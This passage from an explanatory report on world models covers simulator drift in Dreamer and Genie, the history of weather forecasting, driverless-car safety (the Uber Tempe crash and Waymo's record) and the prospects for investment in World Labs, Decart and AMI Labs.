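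Many developers also subtract a penalty from the score of any plan on which the ensemble's predictions disagree. In the example above, a large enough penalty would stop the planner from choosing the unfamiliar plans, but it would also rule out any that were better. Ni and colleagues show this with two slot machines, where the data cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. A program with a heavy penalty always plays A, even if B pays out far more often. Their own program tries B briefly and keeps playing it if it pays better. Trying an unfamiliar option this way is sensible when the risk is losing one coin, but not when a robot could fall down the stairs.

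Predicting in a compressed latent space, as JEPA models do, leaves out irrelevant detail that could add errors. *SkyJEPA* (2026) tested this on models of quadrotors (drones with four propellers) and found that errors built up more slowly in a latent model than in one that fed its predictions of the drone's physical state back into itself. But compression may also discard something important, such as a small, distant fireball in the video game *Doom*.

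A model can also predict a whole sequence at once, so it doesn't build on its own output. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such a model accumulated less error than models that predict one step at a time. This approach is harder to use when somebody else will choose actions along the way, because those actions aren't known when the model makes its prediction.

Frequent sensor corrections stop errors from building up. In the worst row of the first table, a robot that measures its true position every ten steps keeps its error below about 16 centimetres, when it would otherwise grow to more than a kilometre. Corrections only work for things the sensors can detect, and they can't undo events such as a glass falling.

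More frequent checking can make a robot perform worse if it has learned by copying people. Each new decision is another chance to make a mistake that takes the robot into a situation its training didn't cover. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that this risk was a significant reason to act for longer between observations only when the robot had learned from very few demonstrations (100, the smallest number tested).

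Sensors correct the model's estimate of the current state, but its rule for predicting the next state may still be wrong. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that developers should use real trials to improve the model as well as the agent. A few rounds of the real Doom would have provided examples of the fireballs that were missing from the model's simulated game. But real trials take time and money, which is why developers wanted a model in the first place. Yang notes that checking a scientific result can take months.

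### Dreamer

The Dreamer programs combine several of these remedies. The first, published by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2020, learned a latent model of its surroundings and trained its controller on rollouts in that model. The third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the newest version, Dreamer 4. It was the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, without practising in the game. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI program while using a hundredth as much data.

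This doesn't mean its model can predict 20,000 steps ahead. The training rollouts start from recorded moments, and a learned estimate accounts for the rewards that come after each rollout ends. When the program plays the real game, it receives the real screen as it goes, so the model's errors don't build up over the whole search for a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the model to reduce drift. The usual training method made the network output fine, noisy detail, and small errors in this detail accumulated over long videos, so they trained the network to predict the clean compressed picture directly instead. They added a little noise to the earlier pictures the model receives, which made it less sensitive to flaws in its own output. During practice, a penalty discourages the controller from straying far from the recorded players' behaviour. This probably makes the model harder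 to exploit, but it also limits how much the controller can improve on those players.

### How long generated worlds hold together

Video simulators such as Google DeepMind's Genie can't generate a whole sequence at once because they have to respond to the user. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that this makes the task harder than generating an ordinary video, since inaccuracies accumulate from frame to frame. At 24 frames per second, a minute contains 1,440 frames. To have an even chance of getting through that minute without a serious error, a simulator could average no more than about one such error per 2,000 frames.

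Published figures for how long these worlds last are hard to compare. Genie 2 had a limit of 60 seconds but often broke down much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*. Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, but Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported in August 2025 that the model's memory of how a place looked lasted at most about one minute.

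Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), its worlds stay consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction. Some of these figures may be limits on session length, while others describe how long a scene stays coherent, so they don't show that generated worlds now last longer than they did in 2025. Genie 4's worlds are, however, more realistic and include sound.

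Google DeepMind acknowledges that details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. A minute may be enough to practise picking up a cup, but it is too short for a robot to put the cup in a cupboard, clean the kitchen and come back for it.

World Labs took a different approach to consistency with Atlas, announced in September 2026. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model attaches every image it receives to a position in three-dimensional space. When it generates a new view, it can use the images of that part of the scene, however long the camera has been elsewhere. Atlas can also output the scene as an explicit three-dimensional model and generate up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user designs.

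Atlas still has to fill in whatever the images don't show. Given one photograph of a garden, it reproduced the garden correctly but made up the buildings around it. With two more photographs, of a cottage and the main house, it produced a scene that matched the real place.

Fixed positions work better for walls and furniture than for things that move, such as the door in the hospital corridor. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie's worlds are more dynamic than those built from an explicit three-dimensional representation, because Genie creates each frame in response to the user's actions.

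## How long did weather forecasting and driverless cars take to pay off?

Meteorologists were forecasting the weather by running a model of the world forward decades before anyone built a robot. Their first attempt, published in 1922, failed badly, but by 1955 computer forecasts were routine in the United States. Driverless cars first raced across a desert in 2004, and the public could hail one without a safety driver from 2020. Both technologies took longer than their early supporters hoped, for different reasons.

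### From Richardson to a daily service

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes showed how the laws of physics could in principle predict the weather (Lynch, 2004, *Richardson's Forecast*). The laws connect pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, so anyone who knows these quantities everywhere can calculate what they will be a moment later. Forecasters of the time instead searched their files for an old weather map that resembled the current one, and expected the same weather to follow. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson objected that astronomers don't predict eclipses by looking for a past day when the planets were in the same places.

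Richardson tried Bjerknes's method by hand while he was an ambulance driver in the First World War. According to the lecture slide *History of numerical modelling*, he started from the conditions at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910 and calculated the next six hours. He calculated that the pressure at one place in Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals, but it hardly changed. A rise of that size is more than the difference between a severe storm and a very fine day.

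Richardson's equations were a nearly correct transition rule, but his starting state was slightly wrong. The measured winds and pressures were inconsistent with each other, and the calculation turned these small inconsistencies into enormous pressure waves, which made the forecast absurd. *The man who forecasted weather with a pencil* (2026) describes how the meteorologist Peter Lynch later filtered this noise out of the original numbers. With the smoothed data, Richardson's method predicted a pressure fall of about one hectopascal.

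Richardson also estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate together just to keep up with the world's weather. He published the failed forecast in full and hoped the method would work "some day in the dim future", as Lynch recalls in *A prescient vision of modern weather forecasting*.

In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann reported the first successful computed forecasts, which Martin, in *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality*, calls one of the most influential papers in meteorology. They used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and left out most of Richardson's physics. Their model covered a single layer of air and had one rule:

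d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of a patch of air relative to the ground, and f is the spin it has because the Earth is turning. Under the rule, their sum stays constant as the air moves. Since f grows towards the North Pole, air that drifts north loses some of its own spin, which bends its path. This is enough to reproduce roughly how large weather systems move, and the rule can't produce the fast waves that had ruined Richardson's forecast.

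ENIAC took about 24 hours to compute a 24-hour forecast. (In 2008 Lynch repeated one of these forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second.) American forecasters began to issue computer forecasts regularly in May 1955. At first these were no better than the ones experienced forecasters drew by hand, and they became better only after several more years of work.

### A day per decade

Progress since then has been slow and regular. Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that forecasts for more than a day ahead were of doubtful use around 1970, and that by 2020 a one-week forecast was about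 as good as a three-day forecast had been in 1980.

Meteorologists knew the equations, so with a faster computer they could divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes and put back the physics that Charney's team had left out. Cyc's staff had nothing comparable to those equations, and no amount of computing would have helped them find which rule was missing.

Better observations mattered as much, because chaos makes small errors in the starting state grow. Countries share measurements because none can forecast its own weather a week ahead without knowing the weather elsewhere. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, used to be much worse than for the northern. They became nearly as good after forecasters learned to use satellite data.

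Meteorologists also find out very quickly whether they were right. Bauer and colleagues point out that they compare the forecast with the actual weather every day. The US National Hurricane Center shows how strict this can be. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that the center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm, with positions for eight times up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures how far each predicted position was from the real one. It then compares the average error with that of a deliberately simple program, which uses the storm's recent movement and the habits of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere:

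skill = 100 × (simple program's error − forecast's error) ÷ simple program's error

In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts for two days ahead had a skill of 72%, meaning that they missed by 28 miles for every 100 miles by which the simple program missed. This comparison helps separate skill from an easy season, because storms that are easy to forecast reduce both errors. Over roughly two decades, the center has cut its errors for one to three days ahead by about 75%.

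People could use weather forecasts before any of this work was finished. A service that can forecast only one day ahead can still warn a fishing boat to stay in port, and once it can forecast two days ahead, farmers can use it too.

### Learned weather models

For seventy years, nearly all the leading forecasting programs predicted the weather by solving the equations of physics. Learned models also start from current conditions, but they predict the next state from patterns in past weather. In 2023 GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, beat the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures tested.

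Hurricanes were harder to forecast, because the large currents that steer a storm and the small core that sets its strength seemed to need different models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes one model that handles both. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would usually take about a decade. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one Google chip, so in 2026 forecasters could look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

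DeepMind's model has also done well at forecasting storms in real time, which matters because tests on past storms can overstate a model's accuracy. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025, the first season in which the hurricane center used such models in its daily work, DeepMind's predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts did from 12 to 72 hours ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports a wider gap for the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's errors in predicting a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than the official ones, although the two were about equally accurate on strength. The human forecasters could consult DeepMind's model too, but they change their forecasts gradually because an evacuation can't be reversed every six hours, and this explains some of the gap.

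TechSpot reported a larger gap for 2025, with an average five-day error of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for the main American physics-based model. But the American model was one of the weakest that year, so the comparison with the official forecasts is fairer.

The retired forecaster James Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that such models look for subtle patterns in historical records, and the station's report describes them as having no knowledge of physics. Engineers don't write physics into the models, but the records contain a great deal of it. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that most of these models learn from *reanalyses*, global datasets that combine observations from many decades. Meteorologists make a reanalysis by running a modern physics-based model over the old measurements to fill the gaps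 between weather stations with plausible values. The learned models therefore depend on physics-based models for both their training data and the estimate of today's weather from which they start.

AI weather models need a lot of data. DeepMind's hurricane model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) says the storm records went back 45 years. One global weather map every six hours for 45 years makes about 66,000 maps, each followed by the weather the model should have predicted. Public weather services had been collecting this data since the 1970s. If they hadn't, no company could have bought it in 2020.

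The models do worse where the record is thin or blurred. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate the strength of storms. The European centre's learned model was so poor at this that, by Lowry's account, a forecast based only on past averages would have done better. A simple correction has since cut the model's error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. DeepMind avoided much of the problem by adding storm records that experts had checked by hand.

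In 2025 Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest hurricanes from the training data of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, and it then failed to predict any storm of that strength. When they removed the strongest hurricanes from only one ocean, the model still predicted them there because it had learned from those in other oceans. Its failure to predict storms stronger than any in its training data is a serious limitation in a warming climate.

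### Races and promises

In March 2004 the defence agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle got stuck after about seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, led by one from Stanford University. In 2007 six vehicles finished a race through the streets of a disused air base, among other moving cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project, later called Waymo, in January 2009.

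The 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the organisers had chosen every kind of situation the cars would meet, so the progress up to then was weak evidence that driverless taxis were only a few years away. Companies' forecasts from the following decade resemble Lenat's for Cyc.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | In 2017 Waymo was giving trial rides to selected families near Phoenix. It opened a service without safety drivers to the public there in 2020 |
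| 2016 | Ford: a taxi without a steering wheel in service by 2021 | Never in service. Ford stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing the software, in 2022 |
| 2016 | Tesla's Elon Musk: a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
| 2017 | General Motors: a driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
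| 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast was the most accurate of these. It was about three years too early, and the service that then arrived covered part of one metropolitan area. The other forecasters assumed that a car that could handle most of a journey would soon handle all of it.

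The delays were expensive. A McKinsey estimate that Bloomberg quoted in 2022 put the driverless car industry's spending at about $100 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what the software was calculating as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the car hit her.

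| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
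| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal assigned to its type. It normally assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along it. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

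Each time the software reclassified the woman, it also deleted the record of where she had been. This design was disastrous because a program can't work out an object's direction from a single position. If an object was five metres to the left of the car's lane a moment ago and is four metres away now, it is approaching the lane, but a program that has deleted the earlier position can't detect that. The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as stationary.

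Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing, so the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of reaching the other side. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never recognised her as one.

Uber had limited how sharply the software could brake, so the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, but about 22 metres away when the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the crash. The software then did nothing for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent the car from braking violently at false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

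Uber was relying on the safety driver to intervene. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including the company's failure to guard against the loss of attention that Bainbridge described in 1983.

Uber's safety drivers knew about the situation that led to this crash, but nobody had put it into the model. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. They had even practised for it with motorised dummies.

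After the crash, Uber updated its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. When the company replayed the crash in simulation with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This shows that the fault could be fixed, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case whose outcome it already knew.

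### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Fixing known faults is not enough, because cars also meet situations that nobody has recorded. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each turns up on average once in 10 million miles, so that a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles. A fleet that has driven a million miles will have met only about 95 kinds. If engineers make the cars handle all 95, the cars will still meet an unfamiliar kind about every 11,000 miles. After 10 million miles, the fleet will have met about 632 kinds. If the cars can handle all of those, they will meet an unfamiliar one about every 27,000 miles, which is only about two and a half times as rare after ten times as much driving.

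Deaths are rarer still. In 2013 American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is approximately e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, the developer needs a distance so long that a fleet with that rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

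e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12 and a half years to cover that distance. The required distance rises to 435 million miles if one person dies along the way, and to 578 million if two people die. When RAND published its result, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, according to Fortune (2016).

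Showing that the cars are better than people takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better cars about 44. Chance typically moves such a count up or down by six or seven, so nobody could tell the two apart over a much shorter distance.

Developers can learn faster from less serious crashes, which are far more common. In its first 7.14 million miles without a human driver, up to October 2023, Waymo had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers. Waymo therefore had about four such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20, and that difference is too large to be luck. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles and reported about 90% fewer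 crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

These figures come from Waymo, but they rest on crash reports that American law requires, and they are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, because drivers with the 2013 death rate would have caused only about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles. A count of zero, one or two would be consistent with either a higher or a lower death rate. Waymo has also kept changing its software and moving to new cities, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

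### What the cars do now

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In February, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's revenue separately, but at an assumed $20 a ride, those rides would bring in a little over $400 million a year. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors that February, about 40 times as much. It has a real business, but it is still a long way from repaying what it cost.

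There are signs that Waymo has begun to affect the rest of the ride-hailing market. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other things changed in the city over the same period, so Waymo may have caused only part of the fall.

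The cars still make mistakes that a learner driver would not. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the United States. In an Atlanta case that led to a federal investigation, the car stopped for the bus, then drove around it while the bus's lights were flashing. The Austin school district counted at least 19 such incidents in a few months, and said five of them happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them.

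School buses are about as common as jaywalkers. A large record of safe driving had not revealed the fault, partly because passing a stopped bus is usually harmless and doesn't show up in crash statistics unless the car hits a child stepping out.

### What set the pace

Meteorologists went from their first successful forecasts to a daily service in five years, while driverless cars took 15 years to go from driving in the desert to carrying paying passengers without a safety driver. The cars had much better computers, so computing power can't explain the difference.

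One explanation is that errors have different consequences in the two fields. A wrong forecast in 1955 left people about as well off as they would have been without it, and a forecaster could overrule the computer before anyone saw the result. A self-driving taxi is worth little more than an ordinary one until it no longer needs a driver, and by then nobody in the car is ready to correct its mistakes. Parts of the technology were useful earlier. Automatic emergency braking, which only has to recognise an imminent collision, was already on sale in the Volvo that Uber modified.

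The two fields also differ in the feedback they get. The hurricane center can score well over a thousand predictions in a quiet season, and each one helps show whether a new method is better. A developer of driverless cars can score small predictions just as often, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds, but the result that regulators and passengers care about takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure. Weather services also publish and share their records, while each car company has had to collect most of its own data.

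Another difference is that pedestrians and drivers respond to a driverless car, while the atmosphere doesn't respond to a forecast. There are no equations for what those people will do. Waymo made progress by narrowing the problem, much as SRI had by furnishing Shakey's rooms with simple objects. It mapped each area in detail, limited its cars to those areas and had remote staff available to help them. Unlike SRI, Waymo could then expand one city at a time and charge for rides as it did so.

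Learned models sped up both programmes, but only after people had collected the records needed to train them. Public weather services had collected theirs over several decades for their own reasons, so DeepMind could gain ten years' worth of improvement in accuracy almost at once. Nobody had kept a comparable record of what happens on city streets, so the car companies spent much of their time and money collecting one.

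## When could today's investment in world models pay off?

Investors in world models can make money long before anyone builds a useful household robot. They can sell the company they invested in, or the company can earn money from tools that generate scenes or training data, or from machines that use a world model to decide what to do. By late 2026, some investors had sold at a large profit, and the tools had paying customers. Machines that act on a learned world model had produced good results in laboratories but little income.

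### Selling the company

World Labs, which makes Marble and Atlas, raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock*). In September AMD agreed to buy the whole company for $8.2 billion in its own shares, and on 16 November it announced that it had completed the purchase (Ward, 2026, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*).

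FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* mentions that World Labs' valuation had earlier risen from about $1 billion to $5 billion. The February investors gained about 64% in nine months if the $5 billion included the money raised that month, and about 37% if it didn't. Investors who had bought in at the $1 billion valuation made six to seven times their money, after dilution from the new shares. Their final return depends on AMD's share price when they sell.

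This was a quick and very good return, but it is little evidence of what world models earn. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that AMD wanted the team's knowledge of how AI models are changing so that it could design better chips and compete with Nvidia. AMD already owned part of World Labs, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was an early investor, so the price doesn't show what an unconnected buyer would have paid. AMD's shareholders now bear the risk, and to profit they need the team's work to be worth more than $8.2 billion.

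Amazon also reached a deal with Decart, an Israeli start-up with its own world models. On 23 November Amazon said it would hire Decart's technical staff and acquire its software for running AI models more cheaply on different chips. The reported price of $7.5 billion is nearly twice Decart's valuation in May (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*). Anthropic had reportedly considered buying the company for $6 billion but decided against it in September.

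Amazon's deal to buy Decart excludes the company's world models, Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3. Lucy 2.5 generates live video, and Oasis 3 generates training data for robots. Decart's investors will probably still profit, but mainly from chip software. They may have to wait, because Amazon is paying in shares and the payment depends on targets over five years, according to Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026). In late November the deal still needed regulators' approval.

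### Tools that generate scenes and data

World Labs has sold subscriptions to Marble since November 2025, when paid plans cost from $20 to $95 a month. It also sells credits to developers, who build Marble into their own products. *Announcing the World API* describes film directors who look for camera angles in generated sets, and an architecture service, Fenestra, whose clients can walk through a sketch. On 12 November 2026, World Labs released Atlas with tools for rebuilding a place from photographs, changing its lighting and exporting it to games.

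These customers can use an imperfect product. An architect who dislikes a generated room can generate another, much as Grundy's users could reject a novel. A company can therefore sell the generator without first proving that it gets every room right.

How much they pay is less clear, because reports of the AMD deal don't give World Labs' revenue. If a buyer values a software company at ten times its yearly revenue, World Labs would need $820 million a year to justify $8.2 billion. Earning that from subscriptions alone would take nearly two million people paying $35 a month. That is a lot of subscribers for a design tool, though large business customers would reduce the number needed.

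The bigger companies don't depend on selling world models separately. In January 2026 Google opened an earlier version of Genie to American subscribers of its most expensive AI plan, which cost about $250 a month. The plan covered many other products, so its price doesn't show what people would pay for Genie. Nvidia has let developers download its Cosmos models for free since January 2025, and it profits if they buy more of its chips. AMD can hope that World Labs will increase its chip sales in the same way. Chip sales can pay off well before the customers' robots do, but they won't last unless the customers eventually earn money too.

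Robot developers are another market, because generated scenes can replace some expensive recordings. eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment* lists a connection to Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, among the early uses of these tools. The title compares them to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that impressed researchers but had few uses. ChatGPT followed less than four years later. Many technologies at a similar stage never found a mass market, so world models may not follow the same path.

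### Machines that rely on a world model

The clearest results so far come from research. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model then planned the movements of arms in two laboratories without any training there. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. The trials were small, people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and planning each action took about 16 seconds.

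Success rates like these are impressive for so little robot data, but they would not support a business. In a warehouse that handles 1,000 items a day, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time leaves 200 items for a person to deal with, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time leaves five. A customer can have one person watch many robots only at the higher rate.

Other teams use a world model only during a robot's training. For *DreamGen* (2025), Nvidia's researchers and their partners generated videos of a humanoid robot doing tasks it had never done, worked out the movements in them and trained the robot on the results. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 11.2% to 43.2% in a familiar room, and from 0% to 28.5% in unfamiliar ones. The robot had needed human demonstrations of only one kind of task. These large gains support the market for generated training data, though the robot still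 failed more often than it succeeded.

World models can also save money on testing. In late 2025 a Google DeepMind team used its video generator Veo to predict how well eight versions of a robot-control program would do on five tasks. More than 1,600 trials on real robots confirmed that the simulation could predict which versions were better. A developer who tests only the two versions with the best predicted results on real robots, instead of all eight, runs three-quarters fewer trials.

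Driving companies are closest to earning money from world models. Since August 2025 Comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device for about $1,000, has shipped software trained inside a learned world model. A human driver stays responsible, so the product can be useful before it can drive safely on its own. Wayve, a British company, trains and tests its driving software partly in a world model called GAIA, and Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, based on the world model Genie 3, that can generate rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The announcement showed what the simulator could produce but included no measurement of how much it improved the cars.

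Even when these products earn money, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to the world model. A car company, for example, could have trained its software on recorded journeys or in a conventional simulator instead. The return on the world model is how much better the company does with it than with one of those alternatives, and companies seldom publish that comparison.

### AMI Labs

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, has not been sold and has no tool on the market, so its investors' returns depend on what it builds next. On 10 March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nabla, a medical software company, has an exclusive partnership with AMI and will get AMI's models first, according to HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance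 ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026). Alexandre LeBrun is both AMI's chief executive and Nabla's chairman.

The company's leaders have given reporters quite different timelines, which FutureSearch's *When will AMI Labs first make a product* (2026) collects.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or event |
|---|---|
| January | LeBrun tells Forbes it will take "about one year to get the first things we can use in the product" |
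| March | LeCun tells Wired that AMI will release its first models "quickly" |
| March | LeBrun warns that AMI is not a typical start-up that can release a product in three months |
| April | A trade publication reports that a product for sale could take "maybe five years" |
| July | LeCun tells the BBC that AMI will refine its model for the rest of the year and hopes for industrial use in 2027 |
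| 1 October | LeCun tells Fortune that the first product is coming "soon" |
| 20 October | AMI signs non-binding agreements with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, without giving product dates |
| 25 November | AMI still has no public product, hosted model or developer interface |

Most of these statements could be true together, because they describe different events. AMI could release a research model soon, test another with a factory in 2027, and sell a finished product in 2031. Its researchers have already published papers and code, including the layered model that did well in a maze. When LeCun said "soon", he probably wasn't promising revenue.

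FutureSearch's median date for a first public release is 1 March 2028. It gives a 10% chance of a release by June 2027, 25% by October 2027, 75% by February 2029 and 90% by June 2030. A free model or an unfinished developer interface would count as a release, so profits could come much later. They could also come earlier. LeCun has named Toyota and Samsung as possible partners, and a private contract with either would bring in money without counting as a public release.

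The same forecaster gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised test before 2028. The number is low partly because AMI would have to choose to make the comparison, and LeBrun describes the two technologies as complementary. The forecaster also admits to believing in language models more than LeCun does. These estimates are one person's judgment, and they are useful mainly because they are precise enough to check.

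### What a delay costs

Investors who put money into a risky company could have put it elsewhere, so they want more the longer they wait. If they require 25% a year, an investment of $1 billion that pays out after t years must return

$1 billion × 1.25ᵗ

The table applies this to AMI. Investors valued the company at $4.53 billion in March 2026, including the new money. The third column shows what AMI would have to be worth for those investors to get their 25%, if the company issued no more shares. The last column assumes a buyer would pay 20 times the company's yearly profit.

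| Years until the payoff | $1 billion must become | AMI must be worth | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3.1 billion | $14 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10 | $9.3 billion | $42 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 15 | $28 billion | $129 billion | $6.4 billion |

A company can therefore succeed technically and still be a bad investment. For example, a factory robot that earns its maker $1 billion a year would be a good result in 2031 but a disappointing one in 2041. AMI would have to be worth about $6.8 billion by the end of 2027 to keep up with the 25% rate. FutureSearch's median forecast for that date is $5.5 billion. However, FutureSearch also gives nearly an even chance that AMI raises no new money before then, in which case the company would have no new valuation.

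Investors need a larger payoff from successful companies if others fail. If an investor needs an average annual return of 25% across several companies and only one in three pays anything, that company must return three times as much. After ten years, it would have to pay $28 billion for each $1 billion invested, the same amount that would be needed after 15 years if the payoff were guaranteed.

Investors need less back at the end if they pay in stages, and they can stop if the work goes badly. Ten payments of $100 million, one at the start of each year, must return $4.2 billion at the end of the tenth year, compared with $9.3 billion if they pay the full $1 billion at the start. AMI's investors can't benefit much from this because they committed $1.03 billion at the outset. Early income also reduces the amount needed at the end. If a company pays its investors $100 million at the end of every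 year from selling tools, those payments are worth $3.3 billion after ten years at the same rate, so the machines have to supply only the other $6 billion of the $9.3 billion.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

People who ran earlier programmes usually expected results sooner than they came, as Lenat did with Cyc and the car companies did with driverless taxis. Some causes of these delays still apply. A robot that works alone has to deal with rare situations, and generated scenes help only if the generator gets those situations right. The network trained on shortest taxi routes looked almost perfect until it had to leave them.

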